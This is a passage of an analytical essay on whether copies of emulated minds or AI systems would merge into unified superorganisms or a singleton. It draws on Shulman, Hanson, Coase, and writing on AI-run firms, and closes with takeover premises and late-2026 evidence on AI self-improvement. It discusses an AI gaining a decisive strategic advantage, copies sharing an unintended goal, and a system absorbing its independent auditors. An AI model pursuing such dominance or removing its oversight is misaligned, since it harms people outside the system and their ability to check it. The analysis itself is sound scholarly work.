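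Shulman next considers an unregulated market. Copies are cheap to make, so people would keep making them until wages fell to roughly the cost of running one. If an hour on suitable hardware costs $1 and an ordinary emulation earns $1 in that hour, a superorganism whose copies earn $1.10 can pay more for hardware. It therefore expands and bids up the price. Once the price passes $1, ordinary emulations that live on their wages can't pay for the hardware they run on. A 10% advantage is enough to displace them, provided that the superorganism has it in every kind of job.

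A government could forbid all this within its borders. But Shulman, like Hanson, thinks an economy of emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country that grew slightly more slowly would soon lose a lot of relative power. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one doubles its economy every three weeks while the other, which bans superorganisms, takes four. The first economy would be four times as large as the second after 24 weeks and 16 times as large after 48. The slower country might drop its ban to keep up, or the faster one might spread its way of life by influence or force. Shulman adds that superorganisms could also tolerate far heavier losses in war.

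He concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless some global authority, a singleton, could control the competition.

### Who would agree to be deleted?

Shulman's argument depends on finding emulations who accept deletion, and whether they would may depend on what they believe survival is. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological connection and continuity matter, rather than personal identity. These are the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and a person later. On this view, deleting one copy and continuing with another made the night before might be no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it.

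Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive as an exact copy. One common test case is a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which slightly more philosophers thought the person would survive than die. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed a broader group in 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) that 35% thought the person would survive and 40% thought the person would die. They also asked about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, which is closer to Shulman's subject. In that case, 27.5% thought the person would survive and 54% thought the person would die.

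These surveys asked whether a person survives as a later copy. Shulman notes that a member of a superorganism may have to die for a "copy-sibling", which shares the member's past but will remember nothing of the member's life since the two split. Someone could believe that people survive teletransportation and still object to dying for a copy-sibling.

But the average opinion matters very little, because even if only one talented person in ten thousand is willing, that person can be copied into a million workers. People who believe that emulation kills the original are also unlikely to volunteer for a brain scan, especially if the early scans are destructive, as Hanson expects. The first emulations would therefore probably be more relaxed about being copied and deleted than the philosophers in the survey.

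A person could accept deletion without holding an unusual theory of identity. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would die for her country, and who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. A person who cared only about her own future selves would also have a reason to make them care about each other. Suppose copy B can gain 10 units of something by taking 30 from copy C. A selfish B will do it. Their common ancestor, who cares equally about both, would see that as a net loss of 20, so she would want to make B and C less selfish before copying herself.

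Hanson agrees that ems would get used to deletion. In *The Age of Em*, most ems are temporary copies. Hanson calls a copy a "spur" if an em makes it at the start of its workday and the copy ends or retires by the end of that day. An em who makes a spur thinks of the spur's ending as a part of its own life that it chooses not to remember, rather than as a death. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, close to the 2.5 in the example above.

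A spur can accept deletion without being loyal to a large group, though. It can do so for the benefit of the one em who made it that morning and carries on the same life. That pair might count as a superorganism in Shulman's sense, but it is about the size of one person. For a billion ems to form a superorganism, they must also want the same things.

### Would contracts be enough?

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an October 2011 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepted that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and thought that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply provide most of the gains Shulman described. Farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and this didn't require loyalty to a superorganism. Emulations would also have the advantage that a copy could agree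 to the terms of its life before it existed. It would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running.

Emulations would also need property rights to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people. Hanson argued that once a legal system enforced these rights, it could easily enforce them between copies of the same person too.

The best reply, made by a commenter on Overcoming Bias, is that "no contract magically enforces itself". An emulation that has agreed to die when its wages run out has little to lose by breaking the agreement, since hardly any punishment is worse. This may not matter for a clerk on a secure server, because whoever controls the hardware can switch it off. It matters more for a guard, a soldier or an engineer with access to the servers, and for any emulation that has valuable training and could sell itself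 to a pirate.

So contracts probably achieve most of the gains, as Hanson says, but in the market Shulman describes, even a small further saving could matter. If enforcing contracts between copies costs 3% of output, loyalty can save at most 3%, but a lineage that saved that much could still outbid the others for hardware. It would have this edge only if creating loyal copies and keeping them loyal cost less than 3%. Hanson's next two objections are reasons to think it would cost more.

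### What a single template would lose

Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge their minds into one that has learned everything. A superorganism that always returned to the same saved copy would lose most of this learning. Hanson points out that the copy that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist. The spurs he describes also save money but lose the chance to learn from their work.

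Shulman's partial answer is that a lineage can save a new template after each round of training. It could keep one for tax law and another for bridge design, both descended from the same trusted ancestor. But the emulation trained in tax law may have picked up new values during its years among tax lawyers, so the lineage would have to test its loyalty again.

Whether that is affordable depends on how many copies do the same job. Suppose a thorough test costs as much as 10,000 hours of work. If copies of the template then do 10 million hours of tax law, the test adds 0.1% to the cost. If there are only 20,000 hours of a rarer job to do, it adds 50%. Superorganisms would therefore do best in mass occupations, while independent specialists might keep the rare ones. In a note added to his post, Hanson similarly expects an efficient scale of training, at which all the workers in some range of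 tasks are copies of one highly trained em. He agrees that these copies would find it a bit easier to coordinate, but sees no reason for this to lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

This objection, one of Hanson's best arguments against large superorganisms, might not apply to AI models. Patel's prediction about AI firms assumes that whatever one copy learns can pass intact to all the others. If he is right, an AI system could specialise without splitting into many templates.

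### Shared values and coordination

Hanson also doubted that shared values would achieve as much as Shulman supposed, since "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Alice and Bob, the ideal reasoners who share a goal, are a small example.

He supported the point with a pattern from nature and history. The parts of one animal's brain share values more closely than members of a family do, and family members more closely than members of a species. A team or firm is more united than a nation. Successful systems often enforce loyalty on a small scale but achieve much less of it on a larger one. When the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may also drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

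Shulman could reply that no family or nation in this record could save its members, test duplicates of them and restore the originals. Restoring from a file prevents drift in a way that no army or church could. Bostrom and Shulman add that a population of copies provides a lot of data for predicting each copy's behavior, which should make coordination easier. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence about emulations than about people. But restoring copies does not solve the other problem, that members in different places know different things. Copies restored from the same file every evening also forget what they learned that day, unless somebody writes it down for the next ones.

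Hanson also suspected that making human minds more loyal to their teams would weaken other abilities, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long been adapting minds to work in loyal teams. This is plausible but speculative, because evolution could not run a million trials on one person and never selected for loyalty to copies of oneself.

### Copy clans and nepotism

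Hanson's most distinctive objection comes from the history of families. In *Beware Extended Family* (2013), he writes that in most farming societies the extended family, or clan, organised nearly everything, including work, marriage, war and insurance. People trusted their clan and felt little obligation to be fair to outsiders. Industrial economies need people to move, change jobs and deal honestly with strangers. Places where clans weakened first, such as northern Europe, developed bigger and stronger firms, cities and nations.

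In a follow-up post on Overcoming Bias, he applied this to emulations. Copies of one person have even stronger reasons to cooperate than cousins do, so they could do more damage by hiring and promoting each other. Firms and cities would watch for this and avoid depending too heavily on any one clan. He thought that people who predict new ways to cooperate will transform the economy forget that modern societies already give up a lot of available cooperation to gain flexibility and specialisation.

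The historical evidence is mixed. Hanson cites a study of 124 changes of management in Canadian family firms, in which share prices fell by 3.2% over three days when a relative took over but did not fall significantly when anyone else did. Other studies he cites found that firms controlled by their founding families were more valuable and efficient than other firms. Strong families were also associated with better health and happiness.

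Clans have sometimes sustained large-scale cooperation, too. According to *The Clan and the Corporation* (2015), they were the main setting for cooperation in China over the last thousand years, as corporations were in Europe, because people who feel a moral duty to their group need less policing. *The Costs and Benefits of Clan Culture* (Chen, Fisman and colleagues, 2024) found both good and bad effects in twentieth-century China. When the state made farmers surrender their livestock to collectives in 1955–56, areas with strong clans lost far fewer animals. In the famine of 1959–61, however, more people died in those areas. The researchers think elites used kinship to control people. A superorganism could have the same weakness, since members willing to die for the group would find it hard to resist whoever decides what the group wants.

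Nepotism harms a firm when someone puts a relative's interests ahead of the firm's. If every worker belonged to one superorganism that also owned the firm, the two interests would be the same, and the firm would lose only the wider range of talent it could have hired from outside. Hanson includes poor matching of skills to jobs among the costs of clans, so his objection still applies, but in this case it is the same as the point about specialised learning.

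It also isn't clear who would do the guarding. In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, which also published *A Follow-Up Comment* (2014), the legal historian Mark Weiner argued that suppressing clan feuds and prejudices takes a strong central state, and that societies without one may slide back towards rule by clans. Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that tight coordination within a lower-level group, such as a cartel of companies, can weaken the higher level that is supposed to regulate it. They add that selfless organisations spread over several countries might survive anything one state did to them. Hanson's comparison therefore works best if governments are already stronger than the clans when the clans begin to form.

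### The clans of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book describes how he thinks this would turn out if markets were competitive and lightly regulated. In his scenario, about 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. Each is known by a single name, such as "John", and the leading clans know each other well and discriminate against rarer ones. Clans borrow money, accept legal liability, negotiate wages and take part in politics as units. Ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families or even identical twins, and clans protect their unity by keeping members from arguing or competing.

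Yet an em spends most of its time with members of other clans. Firms copy whole teams together, and team members often retire or end together too. Social groups tend to include only one em from each clan, because having several complicates relationships. Because ems feel secure in their clans, they put their personal energy into their jobs and teams. In Hanson's earlier chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), clans likewise coordinate to advertise the abilities their members share, while individual ems try to show that they are loyal team players.

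The political units are city-states. Most ems live in a few large ones, where shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics and make lobbying expensive. Cities try various policies to limit this. In the chapter on law, *Rules*, Hanson writes that em clans may form coalitions even more effectively than family clans do now, so courts may have to try harder to keep politics out of their decisions.

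This world therefore has many competing units, but the number depends on which ones we count. If 1,000 clans had equal power, the effective number of poles would be 1,000. Even if one clan had 1% of all power, ten times the average, and the others shared the rest equally, the number would still be about 925. But the clans don't seem to have armies or territory of their own. If wars are between city-states, as the book suggests, then by Waltz's standards the poles are the largest cities, and there may be only a handful. Clans would spread across city borders, somewhat as medieval loyalties spread across kingdoms.

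Hanson's clans stay numerous in large part because he assumes that emulated brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully change them beyond a limited set of tweaks. In such a world, Shulman's experiments would yield fewer discoveries, and a lineage could not pull steadily ahead by improving itself. Hanson also briefly considers variations with many more viable clans, clans that fragment, and stronger global government, so he does not treat 1,000 clans as a firm prediction.

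### How large would the groups be?

In his 2011 reply, Hanson concluded that even if more value sharing had more benefits than drawbacks, groups that share values "should be a bit larger than they are now". The clans in his book are enormous by today's standards. He extrapolates from earlier eras to communities of about a trillion, so if 1,000 equal clans made up a community, each would have a billion members. But clans share values less thoroughly than a superorganism would, and each has only about a thousandth of its community's population, which matters much more than its absolute size for who controls the world.

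His arguments are better at showing that a world-sized superorganism isn't inevitable than at showing where growth would stop. Specialised learning, poor coordination and wariness of nepotism all put large groups at a disadvantage, but none of them sets a limit on their size, and each could matter less as emulations got better at recording what they know or at testing each other.

Hanson described Shulman as arguing that emulations would quickly lead to "one or a few" powerful superorganisms. Shulman's paper reaches a more modest conclusion about competition, that most emulations would belong to superorganisms of some sort, and leaves open how many superorganisms there would be. Multicellular organisms dominate the visible living world, but no single one has taken it over. Ant colonies, whose workers routinely die for the nest, fight other ant colonies.

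The market example shows why predominance doesn't lead directly to a single winner. The superorganism with a 10% edge drives out ordinary emulations because they lack its methods. Once every surviving group copies its workers at their peak and deletes them on time, the price of hardware settles at $1.10 and none of the survivors can use those methods to displace the others.

One group would keep growing at the others' expense only if it kept finding improvements that they couldn't match. Shulman thinks that some training methods and software changes would work only on the person they were developed on. If most improvements were like that, rivals couldn't copy them, and the lineage that happened to start with the most improvable person could pull further ahead with each generation. If most improvements worked on anybody, rivals could buy, steal or rediscover them, and many groups would stay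 competitive. Nobody knows which is more likely, because there are no emulations to experiment on.

Shulman thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form than people might expect, but the route he describes in most detail is an agreement among several superorganisms, none of which has beaten the rest. Mixed teams of copies from the rival groups would inspect each group's territory.

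## How large a unified AI system could grow

Hanson doubted that groups of emulated people would grow much larger than today's groups. Copies of an AI may avoid some of the problems he pointed to, so a unified AI system might grow much larger. Economists have asked a similar question about the size of companies since the 1930s, and most writers on AI firms start from their answer.

### Why firms stop growing

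In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when markets can coordinate production. Workers in a market change jobs for higher pay, while workers inside a company change departments because a manager tells them to. Coase argued that markets are costly to use because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for every deal. A company can replace many of these deals with one employment contract, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

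He then asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that organising gets more expensive as a firm grows, and that managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. These costs rise faster if the firm's activities are far apart or very different from one another. A firm therefore expands until organising one more task inside would cost as much as buying it on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

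In a simple version, the nth task costs a firm c × n to organise, and buying any task outside adds m in search and contract costs. The firm stops growing at n = m/c. If c is one cent and m is $100, it takes on 10,000 tasks. A technology that halves both costs leaves its size unchanged. Cutting c to a tenth and m to half raises the limit to 50,000 tasks, while cutting m to a tenth and c to half lowers it to 2,000.

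Coase used the telephone to show how an invention can affect the size of firms. It helps a manager run a distant branch, but it also helps her find a distant supplier. Most inventions, including AI, lower both the cost of organizing work within a firm and the cost of buying from other firms, and the size of firms depends on which cost falls more.

### What copying, merging and shared memory change

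| Cost in a human firm | How AI could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' interests differ from the owner's | Copy a worker that has the right goals | Training may produce the wrong goals, or copies that each want a high score for themselves |
| Communication is slow and loses detail | Give all copies a shared memory, or let them exchange internal representations | The system still has to work out which information matters |
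| Headquarters lacks local knowledge | Merge what each copy learns into a central model | Rare cases, and facts that nobody recorded |
| Managers have limited attention | Run the central model on more chips | Chips cost money and have other uses |
| Activities are far apart | Put a copy at each site | Copies know different things until they next communicate |

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews economists' explanations since Coase of what limits the size of human firms, and concludes that these limits seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. People know more than they can put into words, and most would rather not work. Developers could in principle train AI workers that never shirk, so firms would need to supervise them much less. But developers can't specify everything they want in a training reward, just as employers can't in a contract, so nobody can be sure what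 an AI agent is trying to achieve.

That uncertainty is a serious problem for the owner, but it may not limit the system's size. A million copies with the same unintended goal could still work together, as long as the goal concerns the world and not each copy's own score.

Copying also creates a new risk, because if one model does every job, its mistakes may all go in the same direction and add up instead of cancelling out. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes, even though the trading programs weren't copies of one another.

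### The case for very large units

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) considers companies run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He notes that larger firms already have an advantage in many industries, for example because they can spread a fixed cost over more sales. Companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, and he attributes most of these costs to differences in values. Employees hide information from their bosses, bosses pay for audits, and people spend effort on looking good. If all the workers were copies of one AI, or different AIs loyal to the same chief executive, they could ask each other for information and expect an honest answer.

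A larger system would also avoid a kind of waste that occurs when one monopoly sells to another. Suppose one monopoly makes a chip for $20 and sells it to a second, which turns it into a gadget at no further cost. At a price of P dollars, customers buy 100 − P gadgets. The chip maker earns most by charging $60, and the gadget maker then earns most by charging $80. They sell 20 gadgets and make $1,200 together. A merged company would supply its gadget division with chips at cost and charge customers $60 instead of $80. It would sell 40 gadgets and make $1,600.

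Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of a single AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thought some countries would realise this, put all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused. Bostrom had made a related point in *Superintelligence*, adding that a system without disgruntled employees could also keep its secrets more easily.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that loyalty wouldn't solve everything. He hadn't disagreed with the aims of the large companies he had worked in, but their plans were too big and complicated to understand. Explaining such a plan fully might take a great deal of work even if every worker were loyal. Dai replied with Hanson's idea that each division could operate like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination would be profitable. Shah worried that the divisions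 would then stop competing with outside firms, making it harder to tell which ones were doing badly. Dai answered that each could keep its own accounts and the firm could close any that lost money. That works best if outsiders sell something similar. If a division is the only producer of what it makes, its profits depend on untested internal prices. Shah ended up more convinced that conflicts of interest hurt companies more than their other problems do, though Dai still had some doubts.

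In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. The human Pichai learns about his company mainly through filtered reports and meetings. Copies of the AI version could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every change to its code, answer its customers and pass on what they learned to a central copy. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for that central copy, since a single strategic decision can be worth billions. An AI firm could also duplicate a whole team that works well and assign the copies to a thousand projects, which today's best companies can't do because they are made of people.

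Even so, Patel doesn't think one "gigafirm" is inevitable. He borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen that a firm's internal planning needs an outside check, which profits and losses now provide. A firm that grew too large might become extremely good at meeting its own targets while drifting from what customers want. Patel is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

The best-known argument against central control comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A shopkeeper, for instance, might know which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI turns more of this knowledge into data that can be transmitted, and lets headquarters process much more of it.

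Their model compares two ways of owning N local assets, such as cafés. Managers who own their cafés have more reason to invest effort, because they can fall back on the business if they quarrel with headquarters. Headquarters can make the cafés more valuable by coordinating them, but it can only process K of them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the payoff from a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated payoff that she could get without headquarters. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

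λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés, with λ = 1.5 and α = 0.2. If headquarters can process 20 cafés, the right-hand side is about 6, so the condition fails by a wide margin. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, the right-hand side falls to about 1.2, the condition holds, and central ownership is better. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can be better in some cases where the condition fails.

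Information technology can favour large, centralised firms. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software to tell each shop when to bake, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from roughly half to a third. However, the winners were several competing chains.

### Cheaper trade between units

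AI could also make it easier for firms to buy from each other. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that the costs of using a market consist largely of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. AI agents might do all of these for almost nothing.

The chip maker and the gadget maker, for example, could get the full benefit of a merger without merging. The chip maker could sell its chips for $20, the cost of making them, and charge a fixed fee. The gadget maker would then earn $1,600 before paying the fee, so any fee between $800 and $1,200 would leave both companies better off. Human companies sign contracts like this, but they can fail to agree when each hides what it knows about its costs and customers. AI negotiators that could prove their claims to each other might succeed more often.

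*Going Headless* (2026) applies Coase's reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting parts from different suppliers was too much trouble. If an agent can easily connect the parts, customers will pay the seller only for those that are still hard to assemble.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that many large firms will give way to small specialists, at least in fields where knowledge changes quickly. They founded a company that builds tools for this kind of economy, so they have an interest in the prediction. Their central argument is that 100 suppliers need 4,950 links if each connects to every other, but only 100 if they all connect to one shared technical standard. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters, since any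 hub reduces the number of links, whether it is a central office or a standard that nobody controls.

Klein and Wieczorek's result holds only if doubling the number of suppliers on a task less than doubles the cost of checking it. That may not hold if it is hard to tell whose work caused a failure. Control could also become centralised again if whoever runs the standard starts deciding who may use it.

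Specialisation seems to be a better argument against medium-sized firms than against giants. If keeping a tax model up to date costs $1 million a year, a firm with 1,000 tax questions would pay $1,000 per question to do it alone. A specialist serving 100 such firms would pay $10, but so would a giant with 100,000 questions of its own. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that the companies that supply AI models and data centres may become more concentrated even as their customers split up. Those suppliers are more likely to become poles than the accounting firms are.

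Limited computing power restricts central control much as managers' limited attention does. Every report the central model reads uses chips that could be doing something else, so at some point it is more efficient to let a local copy decide. Distance also limits central control. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person would experience as about seven seconds. That is short enough for close cooperation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the delay in communicating with Mars at about 4 to 21 minutes, which would seem like 7 to 35 hours to the same AI. Copies on Mars would have to make many decisions alone, as rovers already do. But human empires held together when messages took months, even if their distant officials often did as they liked.

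*Structural Dissolution* (2026) goes further and argues that Coase's choice between firm and market "collapses" once a computer system does the coordinating. A thousand firms whose agents traded instantly might look much like one giant firm from the outside, but who can refuse still matters for counting poles. A separate firm can cancel its contracts and keep its assets, whereas a division that disobeys can lose them.

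### What one system cannot reproduce inside itself

Even if organising and trading both became free, independent minds might have some value that a single system couldn't obtain by absorbing, copying or simulating them. One name for this shortfall is the "internalization gap". If the gap is zero, a system loses nothing by taking over the work of every other mind, but separate minds are worth keeping wherever the gap is larger than the savings from integration.

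In research, for example, if ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten copies of one AI all try the same approach, the chance is still 10%. The system can close much of this gap by training its copies differently and telling them to try different approaches.

A unified system would find it harder to reproduce projects that its centre would never approve. Portugal's experts advised their king against funding Christopher Columbus, and they were right that he had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. Europe had other rulers he could ask, and the Spanish monarchs eventually paid for the voyage. A unified system could give some of its parts their own budgets and promise not to interfere, but it would become less unified as it gave up control over them.

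Another part of the gap comes from position. Someone who could imitate every decision the American president makes still wouldn't be president. Similarly, Patel notes that General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's but still wouldn't have the millions of hours of driving data Tesla has collected. A larger system could try to buy such an asset, but couldn't get it through intelligence alone.

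Dominance may also create openings for others. A very successful predator runs short of prey, and the surviving prey evolve defences against it. Independent rivals might likewise specialise in exploiting a dominant AI's weaknesses. Specialising wouldn't help them much if greater general intelligence won every kind of contest. Nobody knows how much of an advantage specialisation would give against advanced AI. Recent general models have often beaten specialised ones, which suggests the advantage could be fairly small. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies in which a single strong agent did as well as a team of agents, or better.

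Evans and colleagues put much more weight on the benefits of having many minds. In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social organisation rather than better individual brains. They write that primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups, not the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let people build up knowledge that no individual held in full, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their staff understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their effect on the whole economy. Evans and colleagues expect AI to grow the same way, "like a city".

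This is a good argument against expecting much from a million copies that all think alike, but it is less convincing against a unified system of varied specialists. Many minds can contribute to one institution. Sumerian scribes typically worked for a temple or a palace, and a city usually has a single government. Evans and colleagues also found debates that arose inside single models from training that rewarded only accurate answers. If one model can produce some of the benefits of a group, the internalization gap is smaller.

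Oversight, such as a government's AI auditing a company's AI, is harder to bring inside one system, because an auditor is of little use if the system it audits can rewrite it. But losing independent auditors would mostly harm people outside the system, so the system might absorb the auditors anyway.

### Several giants

None of the arguments for large units shows that there would be only one. Hadfield and Koh think the result might be an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. In a model they describe, firms can merge or split up their capabilities. As it gets cheaper for one firm to hold many different capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to "a few large firms" that each work across many industries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model can't be used to predict how many large units there would be, because it assumes one headquarters.

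The number of very large firms that can survive depends on how costs change with size. If costs per unit of output fall until a firm has 5% of the world economy and then stay level, a firm with 1% will struggle, but twenty firms with 5% each could coexist, as could two with half each. Efficiency would require a single firm only if unit costs kept falling until one firm had the whole economy.

Even then, the advantage might be too small to lead to a singleton. If each doubling in size cut unit costs by 3%, a firm with half the world economy would have unit costs about 7% lower than a firm with a tenth of it. A government could protect the smaller firm in its home market with a 10% tariff.

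Governments have paid before to support a rival to large foreign companies. Large passenger jets cost so much to develop that the industry has room for very few manufacturers, but European governments supported Airbus from around 1970, partly to avoid depending on American companies. Airbus and Boeing now make most of the world's large airliners. States would have even stronger reasons not to depend on a foreign AI system that ran much of their economy.

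Dai's argument is about multiple countries. If three countries each put their economy under its own AGI, there would be three enormous unified systems and no authority above them. Shah thought antitrust laws would probably stop companies from growing that large, so he worried more about governments. He also questioned whether economic competition would eliminate less efficient countries, since a country doesn't go bankrupt because its growth is slower. Dai agreed that such a country wouldn't disappear without a war, but expected it to control a shrinking share of the world's resources and have less influence over the future.

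## Whether a few unified systems in rival hands would stay multipolar

If three countries each put their economy under one AGI, as in Dai's argument, the world would start out with three powers. People who expect a singleton think the number would soon fall to one. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The system's many instances behave as one agent.
2. One agent gets more out of the same chips than a less unified rival, so it grows faster.
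3. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the whole world.
4. It uses that advantage, and no revolt from within ends its rule.

To become a singleton, a unified system needs a decisive advantage over its rivals, a step that people who move quickly from "unified" to "singleton" usually leave out. Unity makes a system grow faster than less unified rivals, but it gives no edge over one that is just as unified. A lead between two such systems has to come from something else, such as more chips, an earlier start or a better training method.

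Unless one country gains a decisive advantage, the argument doesn't explain how the other two would be eliminated. Three unified systems that can't overpower one another, with no authority above them, make a multipolar world by definition. They might still form a singleton by agreement, through a merger or a treaty.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses "AI monotheism" for futures in which one AI improves itself far beyond the rest and takes over, and "AI polytheism" for futures in which many AIs compete. He thinks AI could fuse huge numbers of minds into a single larger one. He prefers to call this a "supermind" because "singleton" implies there is only one, and several superminds could compete or cooperate.

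### When a lead grows

The usual reason for expecting a decisive advantage is that AI will take over the work of improving AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do roughly as much work in a year as a million people. Even if AI progress sped up only tenfold, they write, a decade of development would fit into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at today's pace.

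Whether such a lead keeps growing depends on how much better AI helps to make still better AI. Let A be the ability of a project's AI, and suppose that A improves at a speed of A^p per year. If p is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles the speed of progress. If p is 1/2, doubling its ability makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and if p is 2, four times as fast. Take a leader that starts at A = 1 and a rival that goes through exactly the same stages six months later. The leader's ability, divided by the rival's, changes like this:

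| p | At the start | After 9 months | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 |

If p is 2, the formula gives infinite ability after 12 months. That can't happen, so something, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the leader first. Millidge argues that a runaway needs returns to intelligence that are at least linear, which roughly means p of 1 or more, and that most returns in the real world diminish. The history of research partly supports him. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But chipmakers could never copy their best researcher ten thousand times, so their record may not be a good guide to p.

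The rival is six months behind in every row of the table, but the advantage this gives the leader varies. It also depends on what the leader can do in that time. Breaking into the rival's computers might take days, but building an army of robots or a shield against nuclear missiles would probably take longer than six months, because factories and mines are harder to speed up than software.

### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

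OpenAI has published data that could fit the start of a runaway. In November 2026, its chief scientist released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki wants AI companies to use this measure as a basis for common safety standards.

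Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

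gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, argues for a less dramatic explanation, though: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The jump would then be two years of ordinary human research taking effect at once, followed by larger training runs on chips OpenAI already had. gw presents this as the default hypothesis but does not claim to be certain of it. If it is right, the fast pace should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

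The measurements also have problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact in the data. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far better. In Lorica's example, GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

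A company can also speed up without pulling ahead if its rivals speed up too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI's, and both fall over time. The two curves don't show who is ahead, because companies use different test data and split text into different units. Each curve is better evidence of its own company's pace.

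Full self-improvement would need AI that can invent new methods without people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested this in October 2026. They asked leading models to find a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The AI agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

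That was one method and one test, and models improve so quickly that it is weak evidence about 2028. But it suggests that in October 2026 human researchers were still doing an important part of the work. Both findings could easily be true, since AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster before it can replace them. The table would then be a poor guide for now, because people would still limit how fast each project could go.

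METR also studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, Anthropic knows useful things that its rivals don't, which is evidence that it has a lead and that the lead consists partly of knowledge that could leak.

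### Close followers and stolen weights

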